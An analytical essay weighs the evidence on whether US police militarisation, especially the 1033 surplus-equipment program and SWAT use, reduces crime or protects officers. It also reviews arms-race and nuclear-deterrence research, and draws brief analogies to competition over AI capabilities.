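Congress started arming the police before the shootout, so the shootout was not the cause. As the ACLU of Florida recounts, in 1989 Congress gave the Pentagon temporary authority to pass unused equipment to local police for work against drugs. It made the authority permanent in 1996, months before the robbery. The programme's original purpose was therefore the war on drugs, and better-armed criminals became a prominent justification for it later.

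### The 1033 Program

The programme takes its name from section 1033 of the 1996 law. A police department tells a state coordinator and a federal office what it wants and why, and if they approve, it pays only for transport. A local official described the arrangement to Good Authority as "Uncle Sam's Goodwill Store". The checks have not always been strict. According to the ACLU's *Trump Just Gave Thousands of Bayonets And Hundreds of Grenade Launchers Back*, federal auditors posed as a law enforcement agency and received military equipment with no questions asked. (The ACLU is the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against police militarisation.)

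Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, report that over 8,000 US police agencies had received more than $4.3 billion of military equipment since 1997. The average county in their data received about $58,000 worth a year between 2006 and 2012. Vehicles made up 60% of that value and weapons less than 3%. The rest was gear such as clothing and night-vision equipment, and ordinary goods such as office supplies and furniture. Recipients have to use what they get within a year, which gives a department a reason to use an armoured vehicle even when there is no emergency.

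In August 2014 police in Ferguson, Missouri, confronted protesters with armoured vehicles and military-style rifles after an officer killed Michael Brown, an unarmed black 18-year-old. President Obama ordered a review, and in 2015 his administration banned transfers of some items, including tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets, and recalled those that departments already had. President Trump lifted the restrictions in August 2017.

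Transfer records measure only what equipment a department possesses. A department can own an armoured vehicle and rarely drive it, or drive it to drug searches every week without changing crime or officer injuries. Testing the use claim requires records of what officers did with the equipment, and testing the benefit claim requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### What tactical teams do

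The best records of use cover SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams, whose training and organisation are partly modelled on military special forces. Police forces created these teams for emergencies such as hostage-takings. For several years, an unusual Maryland law required every police agency to record each SWAT deployment in the same way, including its reason and outcome. The political scientist Jonathan Mummolo obtained all of these records for fiscal years 2010 to 2014 for *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime but may harm police reputation* (2018).

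The ACLU had collected a smaller set for its 2014 report *War Comes Home*. Its researchers read 818 incident reports from 20 police departments in 11 states, according to The Nation's *SWAT Teams Armed With Military Equipment Spend Most of Their Time*.

| | Maryland, 2010–2014 | ACLU sample, 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | about 8,200 | 818 |
| Search warrants | 91% | 79% |
| Armed or urgent emergencies | 5% | 7% |

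The last row counts barricades, in which a suspect, typically armed, refuses to surrender. For Maryland it also includes other urgent situations, and for the ACLU's sample it includes hostage-takings and active shooters. Maryland's teams carried out about four search warrants a day and dealt with about three barricades every two weeks. In the ACLU's sample, 62% of deployments were drug searches.

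The ACLU and Maryland figures agree closely on the share of SWAT deployments that were for emergencies, although the departments the ACLU studied were not a random sample and Maryland is only one state. Figures from Utah are similar. The Appeal reports that fewer than 5% of SWAT deployments there responded to a violent crime in progress.

The Appeal's figures weaken a reasonable argument police could make, that a search warrant can be as dangerous as a siege if the suspect is armed. Half of the Maryland warrants were for non-violent crimes, and police found illegal firearms in only 0.5% of the Utah deployments. Somebody fired a shot in 1.2% of Maryland deployments, but that low rate is harder to interpret because a show of overwhelming force may persuade armed suspects not to fight.

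Whether these records contradict the use claim depends on the purpose by which the police are judged. Congress first authorised the transfers for anti-drug work, so drug raids fit that purpose. If the purpose is to protect officers from heavily armed criminals in an emergency, only about one deployment in 20 clearly qualifies. A tester therefore has to choose the purpose before looking at the records, as with measures of a lead.

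Crime did not fully explain where SWAT teams were deployed either. Mummolo compared neighbourhoods in Baltimore and two large Maryland counties. Neighbourhoods where the share of black residents was 10% higher in relative terms had about 10.5% more SWAT deployments per resident, after he controlled for crime, income, education and unemployment.

These records also don't show where SWAT teams got their equipment. Departments buy weapons themselves and get vehicles through grants from the Department of Homeland Security. Alabama Public Radio (2014) reports the ACLU's finding that police mostly used those grant-funded vehicles for drug raids, not for school shootings or terrorism. The Policing Project (2021) suggests that the 1033 Program may not be the real cause of police militarisation. The deployment records are therefore strong evidence about how police use military tactics, but weaker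 evidence about how they use 1033 equipment.

### Two studies that found less crime

Even if police rarely use the equipment for emergencies, it might still reduce crime. Two studies published in 2017 concluded that it does.

Comparing departments with more equipment to those with less could mislead because of selection bias, since places with rising crime may ask for more. Bove and Gavrilova found no relation between equipment and crime in a simple regression on American counties. They suspected that this bias was hiding a benefit, so they used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much equipment a county receives but has no other effect on its crime.

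Bove and Gavrilova's instrument was national military spending combined with how often a county received equipment. When the Pentagon spends heavily, as it did during the war in Afghanistan, it later has more surplus to give away. Counties that ask for equipment almost every year get more of that surplus than counties that rarely ask. Bove and Gavrilova compared how crime changed in frequent and infrequent recipients after years of high and low spending. This is close to difference-in-differences.

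By this method, a 10% increase in the value of equipment reduced crime by 5.9 offences per 100,000 residents, or 0.24%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 fewer offences. Bove and Gavrilova calculated that $5,800 of extra equipment prevented crimes that would have cost society about $112,000.

Bove and Gavrilova's more detailed estimates give little support to the argument about better-armed criminals. Almost half of the reduction in crime was in larceny, meaning thefts such as shoplifting. They detected no effect on homicides, assaults against officers or injuries to officers. Their instrument was too weak to give a reliable answer for weapons. The residual category of equipment, which includes office supplies, furniture and computers, had the largest effect. They suggest that better office equipment may free officers for patrols. But this pattern could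 also mean that the estimate reflects some other difference between counties that request equipment often and counties that don't. National spending has only one value a year, so there are few data points for telling the two explanations apart. In the study's defence, the effect remained when they let each county have its own crime trend.

In *Peacekeeping Force*, Harris, Park and colleagues (2016) relied partly on shipping costs. A department pays more to inspect and collect an item if it is far from the depot that holds it. Moving an 18-ton armoured vehicle costs about $1,000 within a state and $5,000 across the country. If distance from a depot is otherwise unrelated to crime, researchers can compare departments near a depot with those far from one almost as if chance had decided which got more equipment.

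The abstract of *Peacekeeping Force* reports fewer citizen complaints, fewer assaults on officers and more arrests for drug crimes. In the appendix, 10% more tactical items per resident is associated with about 0.8% fewer assaults on officers, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.2%. This is the most direct evidence that equipment protects police, but the estimate does not account for nationwide changes from year to year. When Harris and colleagues adjusted for those changes, the estimate held up, but their instruments performed poorly in validity tests.

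The appendix's estimates for crime are much less stable. The table gives three versions, with standard errors in brackets. The three estimates are in different units, so only their signs are comparable.

| Method | Robbery | Assault | Vehicle theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for the previous year's crime | −1.5 (0.3) | +21.3 (3.6) | −11.4 (0.8) |
| Fewer instruments | −4.1 (0.8) | −150.3 (33.8) | −119.2 (15.5) |
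| Items per resident | +14.9 (6.0) | −11.2 (55.4) | +26.7 (20.6) |

The estimated effect of equipment on assaults is positive in the first row and negative in the second, and both estimates are statistically significant by the usual test. These are checks rather than the paper's main results, but a robust effect would not change direction between them.

Harris and colleagues describe a selection problem in their result on complaints. They found complaint records for only about 100 counties, which were on average roughly ten times as large as the rest. An official also told them that the Pentagon's logistics agency had favoured transparent and accountable departments when it chose who got tactical equipment. Such departments might have had fewer complaints even without the equipment.

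### From two papers to a policy

On 28 August 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the end of Obama's restrictions at the national conference of the Fraternal Order of Police, the country's largest police organisation. In a later commentary, *Re-evaluating police militarization*, Mummolo reports that Sessions said studies had shown that surplus equipment reduces crime, assaults on officers and complaints. The Justice Department's background paper cited the two 2017 studies. Two days after the speech, Mccoy (2017) publicised *Peacekeeping Force* for the University of Tennessee as evidence that the equipment does not make police more aggressive.

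Sessions made the research sound more united than it was. One of the two studies had found fewer assaults on officers, but Bove and Gavrilova had looked for that effect and not found it. The studies also measured the effect of surplus equipment in general, most of which the Obama rules still allowed, whereas Sessions was restoring access to a short list of banned items. The part of his speech quoted in Techdirt's *Two Studies Show Giving Military Gear To Cops Doesn't Result In Lower* mentions Kevlar vests and helmets but not grenade launchers.

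The claimed benefit had also changed. The argument based on the North Hollywood shootout was that officers need military weapons to survive a fight with better-armed criminals. By 2017 the government was defending the programme largely with estimates of its effect on everyday crime. The programme may have both benefits, but evidence that it reduces everyday crime doesn't show that it helps officers survive such fights.

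### Checking the inventory

Political scientists at Emory University thought the crime results looked wrong and spent several years checking them. In *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues (2021) first repeated both analyses with the same data, which National Public Radio had obtained from the government in 2014. They got the original results, according to Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds*. The 2017 authors had not miscalculated, so the fault had to lie in the data or in how they had organised it.

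One fault was that the 2014 data recorded equipment by county, although counties contain many police departments. Suppose that a city and a suburb share a county. The city's police receive nothing, and its crimes fall from 1,000 to 900 a year. The suburb's police receive an armoured vehicle, and its crimes stay at 100. Crime in the county has fallen by 9%. A county-level study would count this as evidence that the vehicle reduces crime, even though crime did not change in the suburb that received it.

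Gunderson and colleagues then examined newer records, which listed equipment by agency because the Obama rules had required departments to take inventory every quarter and submit to audits. These records did not match the old ones. Big Think reports that one source showed transfers to some counties that another did not, and that weapons in the 2014 data were missing from the 2018 data, where they should have appeared. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the newer records, they found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

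Kenneth Lowande of the University of Michigan found a further problem by tracking individual items through 22 versions of the inventory, 3.8 million records in all. Each version lists only what departments still hold, so a researcher who uses one to reconstruct earlier years will miss everything that has since left. According to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020), more than 15,000 controlled items disappear from police inventories in a typical quarter. About one weapon in five is returned to the Pentagon or scrapped within five years.

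Such losses would do little harm if they were random, but Lowande found that they were related to policing outcomes. Suppose two departments each receive ten rifles in 2008. One keeps them, and crime falls. The other returns its rifles in 2012 after crime has risen. A list from 2014 shows ten rifles at the first department and none at the second. A researcher using this list will wrongly treat the second as a department that never had rifles, and its rising crime will make rifles look effective.

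The same flaws affect research that reached the opposite conclusion. Delehanty and colleagues (2017) found that counties in four states had more police killings after receiving more 1033 equipment, and Lawson (2019) found a similar association in a larger sample. Critics of militarisation often cite both studies. The University of Michigan notes that the record-keeping problems undermine claims that military equipment makes police more violent as well as claims that it reduces crime.

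### Taking the equipment back

Lowande also avoided reconstructing years of inventories by using the 2015 recall, which took equipment from several hundred departments at almost the same time. Most departments complied. Whether a department lost equipment depended partly on details that had little to do with crime. For example, departments had to give up armoured vehicles on tracks but could keep those on wheels. This made the recall a natural experiment, an event that sorts people or organisations into groups almost as a researcher would.

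Lowande used difference-in-differences to compare departments that lost equipment with departments that kept similar equipment. If the equipment had been preventing crime or protecting officers, violent crime or attacks on officers should have risen more in the departments that lost it. He found "negligible or undetectable impacts" on both, according to his abstract as quoted by Techdirt.

This comparison is more convincing than the 2017 studies because it does not depend on who asked for equipment. However, it measures the effect of losing equipment, which may not be the reverse of the effect of getting it. Officers who had trained for years with an armoured vehicle might keep some of the benefit after the vehicle was gone. The restrictions also ended in August 2017, so Lowande could observe their effects for only about two years.

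Mummolo's 2018 study does not use the 1033 records. He followed about 9,000 police agencies and compared those that gained or lost a SWAT team between 2000 and 2008 with those that did not. Getting a SWAT team was associated with a statistically significant 6.5% rise in violent crime. When he allowed each agency to follow its own trend, the estimate fell to 4.3% and could have been due to chance. Assaults that left officers uninjured rose by 3.2%, and that result also lost significance in the second test. The estimates give no sign that SWAT teams reduce crime, but they also don't show that the teams cause it, since a department might create a team because violence is already rising.

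In Maryland, Mummolo tested whether months with more deployments had less crime or fewer attacks on police. He estimated that 10% more deployments changed each outcome by less than 1%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The result was the same when he counted only deployments to barricades. But he found small declines in assaults on officers when he gave large agencies more weight, so a modest benefit for big-city police remains possible.

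A study in Colombia comes closer to a true experiment, although it concerns soldiers and not equipment. In *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security* (2023), Robert Blair and Michael Weintraub evaluated army patrols that had been assigned at random to areas of the city of Cali. They found little evidence of a benefit. Residents also reported some additional human rights abuses, mostly by police officers rather than soldiers.

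### What police representatives reply

The president of the Fraternal Order of Police, Patrick Yoes, called the reasoning of the two re-analyses "convoluted logic". According to Techdirt, he said his organisation had never claimed that surplus equipment prevents crime. He said the equipment is meant to protect officers and citizens in life-threatening situations, such as active-shooter attacks, civil disturbances and natural disasters. A spokeswoman for the National Police Association, Betsy Brantner Smith, dismissed the research as part of a political campaign to defund the police.

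Unlike Smith's reply, Yoes's addresses the evidence. None of these studies could have detected a benefit that appears only in rare emergencies, although Sessions had used the crime claim at the conference of Yoes's own organisation, and Lowande and Mummolo had tested officer safety as well as crime.

Suppose that 300 police departments lose their military equipment for two years, and that each normally has a 1 in 500 chance per year of losing an officer to an attack. They would expect 1.2 deaths in total, or 2.4 if losing the equipment doubled the risk. But even if the risk stayed the same, two or more officers would die about a third of the time, so a researcher who counted two deaths could not say whether the equipment had been saving lives. Assaults are much more common, so studies of them have more data, but findings about assaults during ordinary arrests may not apply to gunfights with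 bank robbers.

The recalled items may also have been the least useful. The Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns against federal power, argues that most of the prohibited items were already banned under earlier rules or rarely reached departments. We may learn nothing from the recall of bayonets about the effects of giving up rifles, body armour or wheeled vehicles that can carry wounded people out of gunfire. Lowande's result is therefore better evidence against restoring the recalled items than against the whole programme.

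Opponents of militarisation have also claimed too much. Cole (2021), a campaigner in Portland, told Oregon's legislature that the research as a whole shows harm to public safety, and that returning equipment "did no harm". Not detecting harm doesn't prove there was none. One study she submitted, by Carriere and Encinosa, found fewer assaults on officers in places that had stocked up on armour and protective clothing, although it too used the 1033 records.

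### Weighing a rare benefit against routine use

Yoes's claim can be tested, but only with different records. Researchers would have to collect reports of emergencies, note which equipment arrived and when, and compare how similar emergencies ended with and without it. Such emergencies are so rare that researchers would have to combine records from many states over many years. It is plausible that military equipment saves lives in a siege, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

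The equipment's benefit in rare emergencies also has to be weighed against its effects the rest of the time. Suppose military equipment prevented one death in every 100 barricades. Maryland had about 400 barricades in the five years, so the equipment would have saved about four lives. In the same period, officers forced their way in during about 5,600 SWAT deployments, and somebody died in about nine of them. Some of those deaths may have been unavoidable, and ordinary officers would have carried out many of the searches anyway. But the example shows that equipment can save lives in emergencies and still do more harm than good overall.

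Military tactics may also reduce public support for the police. Mummolo showed people a short news article with a photograph of officers in either ordinary uniforms or military gear. In the larger of his two surveys, with 4,465 people, those who saw officers in military gear beside an armoured vehicle were less supportive of extra patrols in their own neighbourhood, by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. Their support for police funding was also about two points lower. These effects are small, but each person saw only one photograph.

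Mummolo concludes that police should keep SWAT teams for violent emergencies and stop using them routinely. This would preserve most of the benefit that Yoes describes and prevent much of the harm. Both sides usually leave out this option because they tend to argue about whether departments should have the equipment rather than how they may use it.

### What carries over to AI

Arms-race arguments about AI resemble this case in several ways. Developers and governments often point to an emergency, such as a cyberattack with a rival's model, to justify a capability that also has many ordinary uses. Records can show how much of its use serves the purpose that justified it. In Maryland, such records existed only because a law required them. AI companies already log much of what their models do, but outsiders cannot normally see the logs.

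If the best-run hospitals or companies get a new defensive model first, comparing them with the rest will make the model look more effective than it is, just as the Pentagon's preference for accountable departments may have done for its equipment. A staggered release, or a sudden withdrawal of access like the 2015 recall, would allow a fairer test.

Mummolo could compare about 9,000 police agencies, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Similar studies will therefore work better for the many organisations that use AI than for the few that develop it. A rifle also does much the same thing for decades, whereas a model may be out of date before researchers finish evaluating it.

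The police studies provide little evidence about how rivals respond. Criminals are not one organised opponent that builds up its weapons in response to a particular department's armoury, so the researchers could treat the threat as largely fixed. A foreign government or a competing AI company may react to each new model, so a study of AI would also have to measure that reaction. Police departments also have thousands of assaults to study each year, but there is no series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often a more capable model prevents one.

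## Testing whether military build-ups make states safer

Unlike the criminals in the police studies, a foreign government can react to new weapons by backing down, building more of its own or attacking. Deterrence theory predicts that it will back down because it would lose more by attacking, so arming prevents war. The spiral model, which builds on the security dilemma, predicts that arming provokes war. People who argue for matching a rival's weapons usually base the claimed benefit on deterrence.

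Theorists can support either prediction by choosing suitable assumptions. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races lead to war. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 80% of the victim's missiles, and 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter it. Two states with 1,000 missiles each are safe, because 200 would survive. If both cut to 300, only 60 would survive, and either might gain by attacking first. *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticizes their model for relying on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack. In the model in *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace*, an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war or for peace. Choosing between the predictions therefore requires historical evidence.

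### From 23 wars to three

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, used it to find how fast spending was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two powers' growth rates. He intended a high product to mean that both had armed quickly at the same time. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82%), but only 3 of the other 71 (4%). Wallace concluded that arms races at least give early warning that a dispute may turn into war, and that they may help cause the war.

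Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this result for disputes between 1816 and 1970. He counted disputes and measured arms races differently from Wallace, and most of the effect disappeared. War followed 3 of 13 disputes that came after a mutual build-up (23%) and 9 of the other 73 (12%).

The difference between Diehl's two rates is 10.7 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.231 × 0.769/13 + 0.123 × 0.877/73), or about 12.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) is −13 to +35 points. A method better suited to small samples gives −7 to +39. Diehl's data are compatible with build-ups slightly reducing the risk of war or raising it from 12% to nearly 50%. They rule out anything close to Wallace's difference of 78 points. Diehl's description of an "apparent lack of a relationship" is fair, but it doesn't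 prove that build-ups are harmless.

Diehl also reported that about three-quarters of the wars had no arms race before them. The same was true of 85% of all the disputes, so the figure for wars is not strong evidence against the spiral model.

Wallace and Diehl studied much the same history, so their results differed mainly because of their coding rules, the instructions for turning events into data. Wallace's rule multiplied the two states' rates of increase in military spending, so it could give a high score when only one side was arming. If both states increase their spending by 10% a year, the score is 100. If one increases its spending by 50% and the other by only 2%, the score is also 100. Diehl instead required both states to have raised spending by an average of at least 8% a year over the three years before the dispute.

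Wallace also split each world war into separate wars between pairs of countries, so the single crisis of summer 1914 could count as several arms races that ended in war, even though most of those countries went to war because their allies did. He counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a separate case too, although the Second World War had been going on for years and was the reason for their high spending.

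Diehl merged cases from the world wars, which helped to reduce the number of wars from 26 to 12. But merging can only lower a count, so it can't explain why the number of wars without an arms race rose from 3 to 9. That rise must come from Diehl's different measure of arms races or his different list of disputes. Nobody could trace the change case by case, because Wallace did not publish his scores.

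### Trying every rule

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the matter by testing several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive and statistically significant link between arming and war, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table includes one of her tests, which applied Diehl's measure to a much longer list of disputes involving major powers.

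| | Wars after a build-up | Wars after other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's difference is 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 31. That range lies inside Diehl's interval, so their results disagree much less than their conclusions. If Diehl had found the same rates in three times as many disputes, his result would have been close to significant too. But Sample's interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats her 257 disputes as independent, and many involved the same few states.

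She also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending without war were between countries that fought each other within five years. A dispute that ended quietly in 1936 looks like a success for deterrence until the researcher follows the countries to 1939, when it looks like a step towards war. But researchers also need to follow disputes without an arms race for the same five years, since some of those countries fought later too.

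The date of a dispute matters even more. In later work, Sample found that arms races between major powers were linked to war only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may have made such wars too costly to start, or there may have been too few such wars since 1945 to reveal a pattern. Either way, most of the evidence that build-ups lead to war comes from the era of battleships and mass armies, so it may not apply to the United States and China.

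Whether researchers find mutual military build-ups between Greece and Turkey can depend on the coding rule they use. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, writing in the journal *All Azimuth*, report that one group of researchers found build-ups in 1934–36 and 1975–78. Another group found none in the two countries' whole history, including the years when Turkey was part of the Ottoman Empire. The two sides fought four wars and had an obvious naval race between 1912 and 1914, so a rule that finds no build-ups probably misses real ones. Nioutsikos and colleagues propose comparing each country's spending growth with its own average for that phase of the rivalry, because hostile neighbours normally spend more than friendly ones.

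The same naval race shows how even a better rule can mislead. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government ordered two modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later, so Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and the staff officer Ioannis Metaxas began to consider attacking first. Then the First World War began, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. By Nioutsikos and colleagues' account, a spiral was under way and only luck stopped it. But a dataset would show a build-up with no war between the two countries at that point, which looks like successful deterrence.

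### Studying only the failures

Wallace and Diehl looked only at disputes, as did Sample in her 1997 study. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison pointed out in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) that such studies can't separate deterrence from escalation. If arming deters a rival completely, no dispute occurs, so the data omit that success.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that 100 pairs of states arm and 100 similar pairs do not.

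| | Pairs | Disputes | Wars | Wars per dispute | Wars per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arm | 100 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 3% |
| Neither arms | 100 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4% |

Arming slightly lowers the risk of war because it prevents most disputes. The disputes that still occur are the most dangerous ones, so a researcher who studies only disputes will conclude that arming triples the risk.

Gibler and colleagues therefore identified arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is the older literature's best evidence against deterrence, because the sample could include arms races in which deterrence had prevented a dispute.

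Even after correcting for which states get into disputes, hostility could still cause both arming and war. Suppose that war follows 20% of disputes between rivals and 5% of disputes between other states, and that arming has no effect. If 40 of the 60 disputes after a build-up involve rivals, there will be 9 wars, or 15%. If only 20 of the 200 disputes without a build-up involve rivals, there will be 13 wars, or 6.5%. Build-ups will appear to more than double the risk of war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, made this kind of objection to Sample's first article and called for tests with several variables at once, to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

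In a 2011 article, *Just Part of the Game?*, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl concluded that arms races raise the risk of war between rivals but not between other states. If so, hostility may help cause both arms races and wars, but it also determines whether an arms race is dangerous. Sample's later results suggest that the link between arms races and war before 1946 was not simply a by-product of rivalry. A reasonable reading is that build-ups probably add some risk of war between hostile states, though much less than Wallace's figures implied. The 2011 finding also does little to support matching another state's build-up, because people make that argument about rivals, and those are the states for which arms races raise the risk of war.

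Researchers also can't tell from spending data why a state is arming. Nioutsikos and colleagues therefore distinguish a mutual military build-up, which is visible in budgets, from an arms race, in which each state arms because of the other. By this definition, most studies of arms races and war are studies of mutual build-ups.

### What higher spending does over 20 years

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, covers 161 countries over 75 years. It counts as conflict any fighting between organised sides that involves a government and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. By that definition, countries were in conflict in 26% of the years in the data. Almost all of these conflicts were civil, and countries were fighting another state in only 3% of years.

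Their basic equation is:

conflict in year *t* + *h* = country effect + year effect + *γ* × log(spending in year *t*) + *β* × (conflict in year *t* − 1)

The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as having a hostile neighbour, and the year effect removes worldwide changes, such as the end of the Cold War. The last term is included because countries at war last year are likely to be at war this year. The coefficient *γ* shows whether a country that spends more than it usually does is more likely to be in conflict *h* years later.

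For the same year, *γ* is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.008. A 12% increase in spending, about the average yearly change, would raise the chance of conflict by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.1 to +0.2. Without the controls, the same increase is associated with a chance of conflict half a percentage point higher, so most of that association reflects which countries spend heavily and when.

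After ten years or more, the relationship reverses, and a 12% increase in military spending is associated with a 0.6-percentage-point lower chance of conflict (2.4% of the average). The estimate is about the same after 20 years. If a country raises its spending by 12% every year for ten years, its military budget more than triples and its chance of conflict falls from 26% to about 24%, a drop equal to 8.3% of the average.

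When Benmelech and Monteiro separated the two kinds of conflict, they found that spending reduced civil conflict but had no discernible effect on conflict between states, the kind that matters most to an arms-race argument. They also found that spending reduced conflict by 3.6% of the average for democracies but increased it by 0.84% for autocracies. They think this is because democracies are less likely to arm for an attack.

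They then looked at pairs of countries and found that military spending had no significant effect on direct wars between them. They found an effect only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. An 11% rise in the pair's combined spending then reduced the risk of conflict by about 5%, which is about 0.1 percentage points because the average risk for a pair is only 2% a year. In their summary, they write that spending "causes a decrease in bilateral interstate conflict", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

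The estimate for pairs also has a selection problem. Benmelech and Monteiro included only pairs that had been in direct or indirect conflict at least once between 1948 and 2023. They did this to exclude pairs with no reason to fight, such as Nigeria and Chile, but it also excluded any two hostile states that deterred each other for the whole period. When they included every pair, they found no significant effect.

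Benmelech and Monteiro acknowledge that their long-run estimates aren't causal. They argue that the true benefit is probably larger, because countries spend more when they expect trouble, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. That argument is convincing for the first few years but less so after 20. Countries also spend more during a war, and most wars end, so high spending would tend to come before more peaceful years even if it had no effect. Controlling for conflict in a single earlier year removes only part of this pattern. However, the result held when they controlled for national income, left out the United States or counted only conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths a year.

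Their casualty figures are relevant to the cost claim. When all participants in a conflict raise their spending by 12%, annual battle deaths rise by about 1.8%. A country that raises its own spending by 12% loses about 3.4% fewer of its people, but its chance of winning rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. If conflict became 2.4% less likely and 1.8% deadlier, expected deaths would fall by only about 0.6%. This comparison is rough because the lower risk comes from one country's spending and the higher death toll from everyone's, but it suggests that most of the gain could disappear if the rival responds.

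### Two different questions

This paper and the study by Gibler and colleagues measure almost entirely different things, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Studies of arms races | Benmelech and Monteiro |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as arming | Two states arming fast together | One country's spending, or a pair's total |
| What counts as conflict | Mostly wars between states | Mostly civil conflicts |
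| When conflict is counted | During or soon after the build-up | Up to 20 years later |
| Period that drives the result | Mostly before 1945 | After 1948 |

By arming, a government could frighten its neighbour into a war and also discourage rebels at home, so both sets of findings could be true. The results for pairs of countries also do not test for a race, because adding two budgets together does not show which country is arming. If one country spends 90 and its rival spends 10, a 10% increase by the larger country raises the total by 9%, even if the smaller one spends no more than before.

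The findings conflict directly only over wars between states, where the older studies find more war after build-ups and Benmelech and Monteiro find no clear change. The studies may disagree because they cover different periods. When Benmelech and Monteiro used only the data up to a given year, the short-run link between spending and conflict was positive for cutoff years until 1997 and then faded. This fits Sample's finding that arming was more dangerous in the past, although she puts the change at 1945.

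### Does the side with more warheads win?

An AI lead resembles a larger arsenal more than a build-up. People who want a lead hope it will make rivals give way, as well as keep the peace. Two articles in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* tested whether nuclear weapons make rivals give way, and reached very different conclusions.

Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He argued that a state with more warheads than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it could run greater risks in a crisis and hold out longer. In his data, the side with more warheads achieved its basic goals a little over half the time, while the side with fewer did so about one time in six. The difference remained after he controlled for factors such as conventional military strength and each country's distance from the crisis.

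Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened to use force unless another changed its behaviour. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and threats by other states about a third. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools for making such threats. A state can't use them to seize territory in usable condition, and using them would have such serious consequences for the attacker that the threat is hard to believe.

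These results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons and counted different outcomes. Kroenig compared states with more warheads to states with fewer, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compared states with nuclear weapons to states without them. Most of the threats Sechser and Fuhrmann studied involved at most one nuclear state, and many came before nuclear weapons existed. They also counted only explicit demands for change, whereas in Kroenig's data a state could win a crisis by keeping what it already had.

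Researchers can classify the same crisis differently depending on the question they ask. In the Berlin crisis that began in 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and they stayed. Researchers asking which side got what it wanted can count this as a success for the United States, which had far more warheads, while those asking whether nuclear threats work can count it as a failed demand by a nuclear state.

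Both datasets also leave out cases that could change the answer. If a weaker state gives way before anyone makes a threat, Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of threats will omit one of the greatest benefits of having the weapons. They tried to correct for this omission and got the same result, but their correction depends on assumptions about cases nobody observed. Kroenig's 52 observations include each confrontation twice, once from each side, so they provide much less independent evidence than 52 separate confrontations would. The United States was also the stronger side in many of them, and its advantages in wealth, alliances and naval power are hard to separate from its advantage in warheads.

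Kroenig's results therefore give some support to the idea that a lead helps a state keep what it has, but there is less reason to think that a lead lets it force concessions from others. So the analogy supports Anthropic's argument that an American lead would deter aggression better than it supports Amodei's fear that China could dominate democracies, which is partly about forcing concessions.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation also applies only partly to AI. A state can use a better cyberweapon without destroying what it wants or inviting its own destruction, so threats based on it might be easier to believe. But a state can't frighten a rival with an AI capability the rival doesn't know about, whereas rivals can count missiles or at least estimate their number. Revealing a software flaw to prove that the threat is real also gives the rival a chance to fix it.

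### Matching is a choice about an armed rival

These studies weaken the claims that build-ups inevitably lead to war and that arming reliably keeps the peace. In Sample's data, 39 of the 53 disputes after a build-up did not escalate, and none of the tests of disputes found fewer wars after a build-up. But a government deciding whether to match a rival faces a narrower question, because the rival is already arming.

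Comparing mutual build-ups with all other cases can give the wrong answer about whether a state is safer if it matches a rival's build-up. Suppose that war follows 10% of disputes when neither side arms, 30% when only the rival arms and 20% when both do. Suppose also that, in 200 disputes without a mutual build-up, neither side arms in 180 and only the rival arms in 20. War then follows 24 of the 200, or 12%. Mutual build-ups look more dangerous than the other cases, at 20% against 12%, even though a state with an armed rival would have cut its risk from 30% to 20% by matching it. A fair test would compare states that matched an arming rival with similar states that did not. Diehl went part of the way by controlling for one-sided build-ups, which did not change his result. But his data included only 12 wars, so he could have detected only a very large difference.

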